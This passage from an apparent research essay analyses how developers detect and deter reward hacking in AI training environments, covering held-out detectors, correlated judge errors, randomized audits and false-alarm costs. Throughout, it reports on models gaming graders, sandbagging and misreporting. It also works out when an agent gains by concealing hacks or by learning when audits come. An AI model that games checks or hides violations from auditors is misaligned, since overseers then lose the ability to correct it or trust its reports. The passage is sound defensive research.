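Zeng and colleagues found a wider gap on KernelBench. After their loop had repaired 53 tasks, Claude Opus 5 failed every time it attacked them without hints or access to the scorer's code. With access to the code, 81% of its attacks succeeded, and it hacked 47 of the 53 tasks at least once.

The same study shows that repairs can keep removing exploits after the success rate of blind attacks has almost stopped falling. On Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5's blind attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time after five iterations and 12.1% after fifteen. When it had the code, its success rate fell from 72.9% to 63.1%. This is a reason to keep patching with a better-informed attacker rather than stop when a detector stops finding exploits. Across Terminal Bench, KernelBench and the SETA collection of terminal tasks, 295 tasks were vulnerable to Claude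 Opus 5's blind attacks before hardening. On 201 of them, three further attempts all failed after hardening.

These measurements show how exploitable a repaired environment is by a model told to attack it. They do not show what a policy would learn there, because neither study trained one, and Zeng and colleagues leave that for future work. Re-auditing with the same auditor is not enough either. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes checking fresh attempts after a repair against the same standard used to identify the faults, so any blind spot in that standard would persist.

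Liu and colleagues come closest to combining the two, since they trained a policy while adding a rule against each loophole it used. The trained policy's loopholes survived markedly longer under the growing list of rules than those from an untrained model with evolving prompts, which suggests that training also finds exploits that are harder to patch. But the experiment did not compare the policy's undetected hacking with that of a copy trained without patches. No published study appears to have repaired environments until the detectors go quiet, trained a policy in them, and counted its hacks with a method not used in the repair.

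## Held-out detectors

To count what a patching loop misses, a developer needs a detector that took no part in the loop. The simplest way to get one is to keep it back from the start. A held-out detector is a detector whose findings the developer never uses to choose or write patches, only to measure the result. The procedure goes like this:

1. Before any patching, the developer divides the detectors into a patching group and a held-out group, and writes down what will count as a finding.
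2. Both groups inspect the unpatched environments, which gives each group a baseline.
3. The developer patches against the first group until it goes quiet. Neither the fixer model nor the people supervising it see the held-out group's prompts, code or reports.
4. The held-out group inspects a random sample of the patched environments once, and people check its reports for false alarms.
5. The developer publishes both groups' readings, from before and after.

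Suppose the detectors used for patching flagged 40% of environments at the start and none at the end, while the held-out detectors flagged 30% and then 9%. The repairs have reduced the number of environments the held-out detectors flag by about 70%. If people have confirmed the remaining reports, at least about 9% of the environments still contain an exploit, even though the patching detectors flag none. Zeng and colleagues' attack success rates with and without the scorer's code show how much two measurements of the same environments can differ.

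A rise in the held-out reading after patching would be evidence for the number claim, that patching leaves more undetected exploits than before. But the count of hard exploits can also rise when no new ones have appeared. A hack agent that stops at its first success reports only the easiest exploit in each environment, and after the developer closes that one, the agent moves on to harder exploits that were there all along. Counting exploitable environments instead of exploits avoids most of this problem.

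### How looking uses a detector up

If the developer patches a leak that the held-out detector found, that detector becomes part of the patching group. Smaller decisions have a similar effect, such as ordering two more rounds of repair after a bad reading, or comparing two builds and keeping the one with the better reading. Reused test sets have the same problem. Hardt (2015) explains in the blog post *The reusable holdout* that when a team changes its model because of a score on the holdout data (the examples kept back for testing), the model comes to depend on those data.

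*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds how quickly reusing a held-out sample can make its readings unreliable. Suppose a repair fixed in advance has probability $\beta$ of getting a misleadingly clean reading because of chance in the sampling. If a developer has already seen $k$ yes-or-no answers from the same sample, those answers could have come out in any of $2^k$ ways, each of which could have led to a different repair. The probability of a misleading reading is then at most $2^k\beta$. For $\beta = 0.1\%$, the bound is 3.2% after five answers and exceeds 100% after ten, which makes it uninformative.

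Failures use up the sample much faster than passes. If the developer retires the detector at its second failure, a reading that comes after ten answers has only 11 possible histories (no failure, or one failure in any of ten places), and the bound is 1.1%. A fixer that reads a full transcript from the held-out detector receives thousands of bits, so the argument gives no protection. These are worst cases, and researchers who reused public test sets for years did much better than such bounds suggest, though most of them saw only scores.

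### Thresholdout, step by step

*The reusable holdout*, a 2015 *Science* paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, introduced Thresholdout, an algorithm that keeps a holdout set useful for longer. It needs data split at random into a training set, which the analyst can study freely, and a holdout set, which only the algorithm can access. The analyst asks about one average at a time, such as the share of examples that a classifier gets right.

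In a patching loop, each example could be an environment, and the average could be the share of environments that a detector still flags after a repair. The repair would have to be a script that runs on any environment, such as one that deletes later commits, because nobody could write patches by hand for environments they are not allowed to see. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The developer sets a threshold $T$, such as 0.04, and a budget $B$ of failures. The algorithm adds random noise to the threshold.
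2. For each question, the algorithm computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the threshold, plus some fresh noise, the algorithm returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout average with noise added, subtracts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
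5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that changing any single example barely alters the probability of any answer. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing about individual environments in the holdout set and cannot tailor a repair to them.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data. Each of the 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples had a random label and 10,000 random attributes, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. The simulated analyst chose the 500 attributes most correlated with the labels, keeping only those whose correlation the holdout set confirmed. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on that same holdout set. When the analyst used Thresholdout to confirm the correlations, the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points, the size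 of the threshold.

The analyst chooses an error $\tau$ and a confidence level. The formal guarantee is that, with that confidence, every answer lies within $\tau$ of the true population average until the training average has been badly off on $B$ questions. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but $B$ can grow only about as the square of that size, which *The Generic Holdout* (2018) counts as a limitation.

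The constants in the formula that Dwork and colleagues prove are a bigger obstacle for a developer with a few thousand environments. For an error of five points, 1,000 questions, ten failures and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 70 million holdout examples. They don't intend the proof's values for direct use, and 10,000 examples were enough in their experiment, but the developer would be relying on the experiment more than on the theorem.

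Even with unlimited environments, the guarantee would not cover exploits that no detector can see. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if the detector flags environment $x$ after repair and 0 otherwise. Thresholdout estimates the population average of $\phi$, which is the rate of reports, not the rate of exploits. If the detector can't see a certain exploit, $\phi$ is 0 for every environment where that is the only fault, whether in the training set, the holdout set or the population, and the algorithm correctly returns zero. Thresholdout protects the developer from an unrepresentative sample, which doesn't help with a blind spot that is the same in every sample.

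### What zero finds can establish

Suppose the held-out detector inspects $n$ patched environments, chosen at random, and finds nothing. If a share $q$ of all the patched environments contains an exploit, and the detector flags such an environment with probability $s$, then the chance of no finds is $(1-qs)^n$. Values of $q$ that make this chance less than 5% are implausible, so the 95% upper bound is

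$$q \approx \frac{3}{ns}.$$

With a perfect detector ($s=1$), this is the rule of three from medical statistics, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If none of $n$ patients has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a result to ask how thorough the detection methods were, which the formula accounts for by dividing by $s$.

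For 300 environments and a sensitivity of 50%, the bound is 2%. In a collection of 3,000 environments, that allows up to 60 with an open exploit. The bound depends heavily on the sensitivity:

| Sensitivity to the remaining exploits | Bound after zero finds in 300 environments | Environments needed for a 2% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 150 |
| 50% | 2% | 300 |
| 11% | 9% | about 1,360 |
| 1% | 99% | 15,000 |

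The third row uses the average sensitivity remaining after five rounds of patching in the survivorship example. A developer who put the original 41% into the formula would get a bound of 2.4% instead of 9%.

The developer can estimate $s$ by planting exploits and counting how many the detector finds. If it finds 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 27% to 73%, and using the low end raises the bound from 2% to 3.7%. Planting more exploits would narrow the interval. But people can plant only exploits they have thought of, and those are probably easier to find than the ones that remain after patching.

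### Estimating what two detectors both missed

When two detectors find exploits, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, catch a second group and count how many have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

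Suppose one detector finds 60 exploits, another finds 50, and 40 are common to both. The second detector found 40 of the first one's 60, so its sensitivity seems to be two-thirds. If its 50 finds are two-thirds of the total, the total is

$$N=\frac{60\times 50}{40}=75.$$

Together the detectors found $60+50-40=70$ different exploits, which leaves 5 unseen.

The calculation assumes that every exploit is equally easy to find and that the detectors miss exploits independently. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) likewise treats two fallible inspectors as independent. Factory inspectors might be close to independent, but two detectors built on similar language models may not be. The first assumption also fails if some exploits are harder for both detectors to find, even if the detectors are independent.

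Suppose a set of environments has 160 exploits. The first detector finds 90% of the 60 easy ones and 6% of the 100 hard ones, and the second finds 75% and 5%. Within each group, the two err independently. On average they find 60 and 50 exploits, with about 41 in common, so the estimated total is about 74. That estimate implies that both detectors miss only 5 exploits, when they actually miss about 91. The overlap looks reassuringly large because both detectors found the same easy exploits.

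If neither detector could find any of the hard exploits, there could be any number of them and the detectors' finds would be the same. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum when the detectors share weaknesses. Patching makes the problem worse, because the exploits that remain are also hard for any similar detector to find.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Hack agents, transcript monitors and judges are mostly language models, so how independent they are has to be measured. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Among the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models,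 even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Using a different company's model as the held-out detector may achieve less than it seems to, because models from different families can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, and some sentences were ambiguous, so part of the shared error may be a consistent difference between how models and people interpret them.

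Kohli summarises the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Correcting for how hard the items were for weaker models hardly changed the correlation among frontier models. Neither prompt style nor model family reliably predicted which of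 the weaker, open-weight judges would err together. When a frontier model was paired with an open-weight one, the correlation between their errors was only 0.07.

These correlations can be put into the zero-finds bound. Suppose the patching detector and the held-out detector each have sensitivity $s$, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. Both miss an exploit with probability $(1-s)^2+\rho s(1-s)$. Dividing by $1-s$ gives the chance that the held-out detector misses an exploit the other has missed, so its sensitivity to those exploits is

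$$s(1-\rho).$$

With $s=50\%$ and $\rho=0.56$, the held-out detector finds 22% of what the patching detector missed, so finding nothing in 300 environments gives an upper bound of 4.5% instead of 2%. A weaker detector, with an overall sensitivity of only 30% but a correlation of 0.07 with the patching detector, would find 27%. This is a reason to hold out the detector least correlated with the patching detector, even if it isn't the most sensitive.

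The numbers are only illustrative, because none of these studies measured how often models miss the same exploits. A single average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues show that when a few judges share a weakness, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

A held-out judge can also be too lenient because it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the policy. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. After correcting for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). A developer who holds out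 a judge from the policy's own family may therefore get lenient marks, even if nobody has patched against that judge. The study also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so this may get worse.

### Detectors that differ in kind

Changing the model behind a detector doesn't change the evidence it uses, so two monitors that read the same transcript will both miss an exploit that leaves no trace there. A static check or a hack agent would use different evidence. Another option is to change something that shouldn't affect the score and see whether the score stays the same.

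Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, developed a detector of this last sort. In their language experiments, a judge model scores summaries and other written answers. The Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions of an answer that keep the content but change the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. It makes five more that keep the format but paraphrase or condense the content. The judge scores all ten. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is the average score lost by changing the format and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the average lost by changing the content, the test computes

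$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. It flags the answer if $G$ is above 0.6. A clear summary that people also liked lost 0.08 from format changes and 0.15 from content changes, which gives $G\approx 0.35$. A repetitive one with many headings, which the judge scored 8.2 out of 10 and people 5.1, lost 0.31 when the format changed and gained 0.12 when the content did. In games and robot simulations, the test instead varies things like the physics parameters, since a score that depends on a simulator bug should collapse.

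The stress test misses most exploits that don't depend on format. Akter and colleagues collected 450 answers that cheated in other ways, by stating falsehoods confidently, flattering the user or inventing citations, and the test caught only 12–18% of them. A second detector, which checks for a growing gap between the judge's scores and human ratings, caught 67–71%. On exploits that did depend on format, the stress test caught 76% and the second detector 48%. A developer who patches with one detector and holds out another would want them to differ in this way.

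Two detectors like these make capture–recapture overestimate the number of exploits rather than underestimate it. With 100 format exploits and 100 confident falsehoods, the stress test would find about 91 and the comparison with people 118. If the detectors err independently within each kind, they would have about 47 finds in common, and the estimated total would be 229 instead of 200, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to train.

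The detection rates need independent confirmation. For language tasks, Akter and colleagues report overall precision and recall identical to those of the best of their eight combinations of task and judge, so the overall figures cannot be averages of all eight. Their reinforcement learning figures, 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, also appear in an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), which reports them for a set of six other detectors.

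In a coding environment, a similar test could rerun the policy's submission after moving the test files, changing the numbers in the hidden tests or cutting off the network. A submission that reads expected answers from a file would fail. But a fix copied from the Git history would pass every variation, because it is a correct fix. The variations also have to change more than surface details. In the C compiler environment that Zarov and colleagues audited, a lookup table still worked when the variable names and spacing changed.

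Some detectors need no model. One of the six in Shihab and colleagues' set uses checksums and a system-call log to check whether anything has altered the reward code. It would miss a leaked answer, but a policy couldn't fool it with persuasive text. Experts labelled 2,156 of the study's training episodes, and Shihab and colleagues counted each of the other 13,091 as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that judging detectors against this consensus is circular, and they report accuracy only for the expert-labelled episodes.

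### What it costs to hold a detector back

The main drawback of holding out a detector is that known exploits stay open. In the capture–recapture example, patching with both detectors would close 70 of an estimated 75 exploits. Patching with only the first would close 60, so the policy would train with 15 open exploits instead of 5. The developer could find ten of those 15 with the held-out detector, and may already have reports of them.

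A developer can avoid some of this by running the held-out detector just before training, publishing the result, and then patching whatever it found. The result is still a fair measure of the unpatched environments, but the detector can't measure the patched version in the same way. The developer can also drop the flagged environments from training without telling the fixer why. This reveals less to the fixer but loses usable tasks, and the detector's silence on the remaining environments is no evidence that they are free of exploits, because the developer kept only the ones it didn't flag.

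Replacement detectors are harder to find than one might expect from the number of available models. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding a second copy of a judge that differed only in its training seed raised the effective number of judges by just 0.11. A real replacement must use different evidence or a model with different weaknesses, and someone has to build it and measure its sensitivity before the developer needs it. This work will be harder for a laboratory that assigns too few people to finding exploits.

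Compute is a smaller expense. A held-out hack agent that tries each of 3,000 environments three times makes 9,000 attempts, about a third as many as one training step of MiMo-V2.6, although a stronger model would cost more per attempt. Akter and colleagues put the overhead of their detectors at 2.1% for language models and up to 4.2% in reinforcement learning. People had to check 4.2% of checkpoints, or about 25 minutes of work for a ten-checkpoint run.

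Publishing the result also makes the detector less useful. Outsiders can't judge how much it means when a held-out detector finds nothing unless they know roughly how it works and how its makers measured its sensitivity. Once that description is public, other developers can patch their environments against the same detector, and the next fixer model may have been trained on the description.

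## Rotating and random audits

A held-out detector becomes less useful as the people patching the environments learn what it looks for. A developer can slow this by varying the checks. In rotation, the developer cycles through a fixed set of detectors, such as a static check one week and a transcript monitor the next. In random sampling, the developer keeps the same detector but randomly chooses which environments or transcripts it inspects. In replacement, the developer retires old detectors and builds new ones that nobody has patched against.

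### What each kind hides, and from whom

Rotation hides only which detector is in use at a given time. The engineers who run the loop know all the detectors, and after one full cycle they have patched the environments against each one. A vendor who sells environments can work out the set of detectors from rejected deliveries and test against all of them before shipping. The policy has no access to the schedule, but over training its rewards reflect the average across detectors. If only one of five detectors catches a certain hack, the policy is penalised for that hack about a fifth of the time.

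If a buyer picks 100 of a vendor's 3,000 environments at random to inspect, the vendor doesn't know which 100 to clean and has to clean them all. But random sampling doesn't hide what the detector checks for, so everyone can still prepare for that.

Sampling transcripts also keeps the policy uncertain, provided it can't tell which attempts the developer will read. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by a threshold, because agents may otherwise learn "to behave well only when they predict scrutiny". *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a theoretical paper, considers hiding from an AI system whether a task is real or a test. The uncertainty could sometimes lead a misaligned system to reveal itself, and could also make it behave better. Models can sometimes recognize a test anyway, as Claude Opus 4.6 did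 when it worked out that it was taking BrowseComp.

Replacing a detector hides what the new one checks for from the policy, the engineers and the vendor until its first findings reach them. The new detector can also catch exploits that every earlier one missed, if its errors differ enough from theirs.

Dropping the old checks is risky, though. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), covering an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, notes that companies tend to trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. In a well-patched collection of environments, a check for later Git commits should flag nothing, because the patch works. If the developer drops the check, the leak can return unnoticed in the next batch. It is safer to add new checks and keep the old ones that take little effort to run.

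### Why rotation leaves the shared blind spot

Suppose a developer rotates three monitors. Monitor A detects Git lookups and edited tests, B detects edited tests and hard-coded answers, and C detects hard-coded answers and Git lookups. None of them detects a slowed-down reference program, the exploit that blind attacks missed on KernelBench. If the monitors are used equally often, each of the other three exploits has a two-thirds chance of being checked by a monitor that detects it. The slowed-down reference program goes undetected whatever the order or odds of the rotation.

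*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models how an agent would respond to audits. Each way of cheating takes some effort, and an audit adds an expected penalty of $p_j\Delta$ to route $j$, where $p_j$ is the chance of detection and $\Delta$ is the penalty. The agent chooses the route with the lowest total of effort and expected penalty, or works honestly if that takes less effort. For the slowed-down reference program, $p_j$ is zero, so a larger penalty raises the total for every other way of cheating but not for this one. If honest work takes more effort than this route, the larger penalty can displace cheating to it.

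Rotating the monitors still covers more exploits than using any one of them, since each monitor here detects only two exploits and together they detect three. But running all three every time would cover the same exploits without the gaps between turns. The main argument for rotating them instead is that it costs less.

### Gans and Holden's model

Audits during training can deter a policy from hacking as well as find its hacks. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use the economics of law enforcement to work out when deterrence would succeed. In their model, a provider commits to a lottery over evaluators and sets the sanctions and the training objective. An agent that understands the lottery chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into concealing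 it, for instance by rewriting its command history. Agents come in different types, and the provider wants to deter all of them.

Gary Becker showed that misconduct isn't worthwhile when the expected sanction exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if the sanction is severe enough. Limited wealth restricts how large a sanction on a person can be, but the provider of an AI agent writes its objective and can set a penalty of any size.

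Concealment complicates this. Let $g$ be the gain from a violation, $p$ the probability of an audit and $S$ the sanction. Concealing to degree $x$ costs the agent $c(x)$ and leaves a probability $d(x)$ that an audit detects the violation. The violation is then worth $g-c(x)-p\,d(x)\,S$ to the agent, and the provider deters it if this is no better than zero for every $x$:

$$p\;\geq\;\frac{1}{S}\,\max_x\frac{g-c(x)}{d(x)}.$$

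For example, take a task that the agent can't solve, so that stopping earns nothing and a successful hack earns 3. An audit detects an open hack 90% of the time. Hiding the hack costs 1 and cuts detection to 30%. With a sanction of 10:

| Audit probability | Value of an open hack | Value of a hidden hack | Agent's best choice | Chance of catching that hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.7 | Open hack | 9% |
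| 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 | Hidden hack | 6% |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0.5 | Hidden hack | 15% |
| 70% | −3.3 | −0.1 | Stop | – |

Doubling the audits from 10% to 20% makes the agent hide, and the chance of catching it drops from 9% to 6%. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that continue conceal more, and the chance of catching them can fall. This supports the reading claim without relying on patching. A developer who doubled the audits and caught a third fewer hacks might conclude that hacking had declined, even though the agent was hacking every time.

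In this example, the provider needs to audit about 67% of attempts. If the sanction were 100 instead of 10, auditing 6.7% would be enough. Gans and Holden show that such rare audits can deter every type of agent, but only under three conditions.

The evidence has to survive the agent's attempts to conceal it. If erasing all trace of the hack reduces the agent's payoff by 2, it still gains 1, whatever the audit rate and the sanction. The agent must also be unable to learn before it acts whether it will be audited. If finding out reduces its payoff by 0.3, it will hack only when no audit is coming, for an expected gain of $3(1-p)-0.3$. The provider would then have to audit 90% of attempts to remove that gain, however large the sanction $S$. The agent therefore benefits most from finding out when audits are rare but severe. A developer can largely avoid this problem by waiting until an attempt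 has ended to draw whether it will be audited.

Finally, it must be possible to increase the sanction. If the worst outcome is losing the 3 points, an open hack is worth $3(1-0.9p)$, which is positive even at an audit rate of 100%. Gans and Holden argue that the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack met neither this condition nor the one on the timing of the draw. The agents expected disqualification at worst, mostly on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and because the grader was fixed in advance, they could benefit from learning about it. However, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it.

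Before training there is no policy to deter, but the vendor may still respond to incentives. If the buyer only refuses to pay for each faulty environment, the vendor forfeits just the payment for those environments. A contract that lets the buyer reject a whole batch over a few confirmed exploits would come closer to a scalable sanction.

### Whether a policy in training responds to rare audits

One objection is that a policy in training doesn't calculate odds. It changes only in response to rewards it has received, and Gans and Holden concede that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its actions. For example, a common version of group-relative training limits the effect of a large penalty by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that in a group of sixteen, the advantage of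 a caught hack then can't fall below −3.75, however large the penalty. As the penalty on a single caught hack grows, every other attempt in the group, including any hack that escaped the audit, ends up with an advantage of about +0.25.

A developer can leave out the division. Li and colleagues show that audits then affect the expected update only through the audit probability multiplied by the size of the correction, as in Becker's argument. However, rare audits with large penalties make individual updates noisier.

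Their experiments used the coding environment from Wong and colleagues' study, starting from a model that hacked in about a quarter of its attempts. They could fully check at most a third of the attempts that passed, and a caught hack received a reward of −2.5 instead of 3.5. When the researchers chose which attempts to check at random, between 36% and 56% of attempts were still hacks late in training. When they instead chose attempts from the groups with the fewest passes, under the same limit, hacking fell to nearly zero within about ten steps, and the run used about half as many checks.

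Part of the explanation is that an uncaught hack has an advantage of 3.75 when it is the only pass among sixteen attempts, but just 0.25 when fifteen pass. Another part may be that, by a rough calculation, a hack under random audits earned on average $3.5-0.33\times 6\approx 1.5$, more than an honest attempt earns on problems the policy solves less than about a third of the time.

Random audits sometimes work. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a very small model learned to replace digits according to rules, and randomly auditing 25%, 50% or 100% of accepted answers reduced hacking at every rate. Li and colleagues also reduced hacking with random audits in a second environment by scaling up the penalty to make up for the attempts they didn't audit. The resulting models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with targeted audits.

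Targeting makes audits more predictable, and Gans and Holden's argument depends on unpredictability. When Li and colleagues scored a caught hack as an ordinary failure, with no further penalty, hacking spread to unaudited groups. A developer could spend most of the audit budget on groups with few passes and use the remainder to audit other groups at random.

All of these experiments had a reliable way to recognise a hack in an audited attempt, and Li and colleagues list this as an assumption. The experiments therefore show how to spread a limited number of good checks over many attempts. An exploit that the full check also accepts would still be rewarded under any of these schemes.

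### Lowering the gain from an exploit

If sanctions can't deter a hack because the agent can erase the evidence, the provider can make an alternative more attractive. Gans and Holden propose giving the agent credit for stopping when it can't complete a task by authorised means. In the example above, a credit of 1 cuts the audit rate needed from 67% to 33%. When the agent could erase all trace of the hack, sanctions had no effect and the hack left a profit of 1, so any credit above 1 makes stopping the better choice.

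The credit for stopping also rewards the policy for giving up on hard tasks. With 3 points for a pass and 1 for stopping, a policy that solves a task less than a third of the time does better to stop, even though it could often learn the most from such tasks. The developer can instead give the credit only on tasks known to have no honest solution, including some broken on purpose. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the policy can tell a broken task from a hard one, which is a skill worth training.

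A related proposal is to reward the policy for reporting that a task is exploitable. The policy would file reports through a tool, and an accepted report would earn slightly more than a pass, say 1.1 points instead of 1. For a report to be accepted, the policy would have to submit two nearly identical solutions that plainly don't do the task, one of which is still graded as a pass because it uses the exploit. The developer would use environments it believes to be secure to catch false reports, and environments with planted exploits to catch policies that hack without reporting it. Nobody appears to have tested the full scheme.

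The bonus would do little by itself. If one of sixteen attempts reports the exploit, another uses it and the rest fail, the report gets an advantage of about +0.97 and the hack +0.87, so the update makes both more likely. The larger benefit would come from the patch that follows the report, after which the hack gets no reward. The policy would also serve as a detector that, unlike a fixed set of checks, improves as the policy gets better at finding exploits.

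One objection is that models may not report honestly. When UK AISI asked models about their own cheating in cybersecurity tests, the models called it wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented it as permitted, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Training may make reports more honest. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions, and rewarded that report only for honesty. In stress tests, the model broke a rule and hid it 4.4% of the time. Its reports became more accurate even as its answers got better at fooling a weak judge.

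OpenAI presents these confessions as a way to diagnose misconduct, not to prevent it. They cover only what the model identifies as a violation. If the model passes a weak test with faulty code that it classifies as correct, it would not report a violation, and the exploit would remain.

A harder objection to rewarding the policy for reporting exploits is that this teaches it to search for them, and it could use that skill where no reporting tool exists. Requiring a working demonstration doesn't prevent this. A developer could reduce the risk by offering the tool in only a small share of training, but it would receive fewer reports.

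### What the false alarms cost

People still need to confirm what the checks find, even when the checks vary. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) almost certainly describes the same study, since the auditor models, the types of misbehaviour and the background case all match.

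Hall and Thompson reran and extended a test by METR, using agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. The models tested as auditors included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The transcripts contain few natural examples of misbehaviour, and those are not very diverse, so the catch rate could be lower on unfamiliar exploits.

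The ratio of false alarms to catches depends on the base rate, meaning the share of transcripts that contain a hack. With 98% sensitivity and 5% false alarms, three false alarms for every two catches would correspond to a base rate of about 3.3%. The following table applies the same two rates to 25,000 attempts, roughly one training step of MiMo-V2.6:

| Base rate | Real catches | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
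|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1% | 3,455 | 1,074 | 76% |
| 3.3% | 809 | 1,209 | 40% |
| 2% | 490 | 1,225 | 29% |
| 0.8% | 196 | 1,240 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 25 | 1,249 | 2% |

Published rates span most of this range and go beyond it. The highest rate in the table is UK AISI's for GPT-5.4, which The Decoder notes is a lower bound. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe cases of evading monitors and of overstating success, each in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward-hacking rates from the security company Gray Swan, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of these rates comes from a patched training environment.

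At a base rate of 2%, the upper limit Xiaomi reported for confirmed hacks, reviewers would face 1,715 alarms per step. At five minutes each, that is about 143 hours per step, or 4,300 hours for thirty steps. According to Help Net Security, the people who monitor Anthropic's internal coding agents review roughly thirty summaries a week, after automated layers filter the traffic. At that pace, reviewing the alarms from a single step would take more than a year.

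Successful patching reduces the number of exploits caught but barely changes the number of false alarms. If the base rate of exploits falls from 2% to 0.1%, catches fall twentyfold, but the reviewers' workload falls by only about a quarter. Reviewers would then spend nearly all their time on innocent attempts, and a manager could easily take the low yield as a reason to stop checking.

Better detectors would help more than extra reviewers. A trained detector in *hacktrace* (2026) caught 98% of coding shortcuts and falsely flagged only 1% of other attempts. If 2% of attempts were shortcuts, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Another detector in the same comparison caught 92% of shortcuts overall but only 71% where the model could edit the tests, so performance can vary considerably between environments. A cheaper monitor can raise many more false alarms. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*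 (2026), a monitor with eight billion parameters flagged 26% to 48% of honest attempts, depending on the set-up and whether the attempt had succeeded. On 25,000 attempts, that would mean roughly 6,000 to 12,000 false alarms.

Long transcripts also make audits more expensive. Hall and Thompson recount that METR spent about $400,000 on model use to investigate the Hugging Face incident. That is around $300 for each of about 1,300 agent transcripts, although the total also covered other records and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

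Human review isn't a dependable final check either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors spent 90 minutes on each transcript. Their median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged work and 40% for innocent work. If 1% of transcripts contained sabotage, only about 1.6% of the transcripts they rated above 50% would contain it. Subtle sabotage of research is harder to recognise than a copied fix, but the exploits that survive patching may also look more like legitimate work.

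Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are much better at estimating how common misbehaviour is than at catching every case. A reviewer who checks a random 100 of the 1,715 alarms would find about 29 real ones, give or take nine, which is enough for a usable estimate of the hacking rate among flagged attempts. But if a rare exploit accounts for five of the alarms, the sample has about a one-in-four chance of including it. The developer can improve those odds by grouping the alarms according to the commands and files involved and reviewing at least one from each group.

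## Independent red teams

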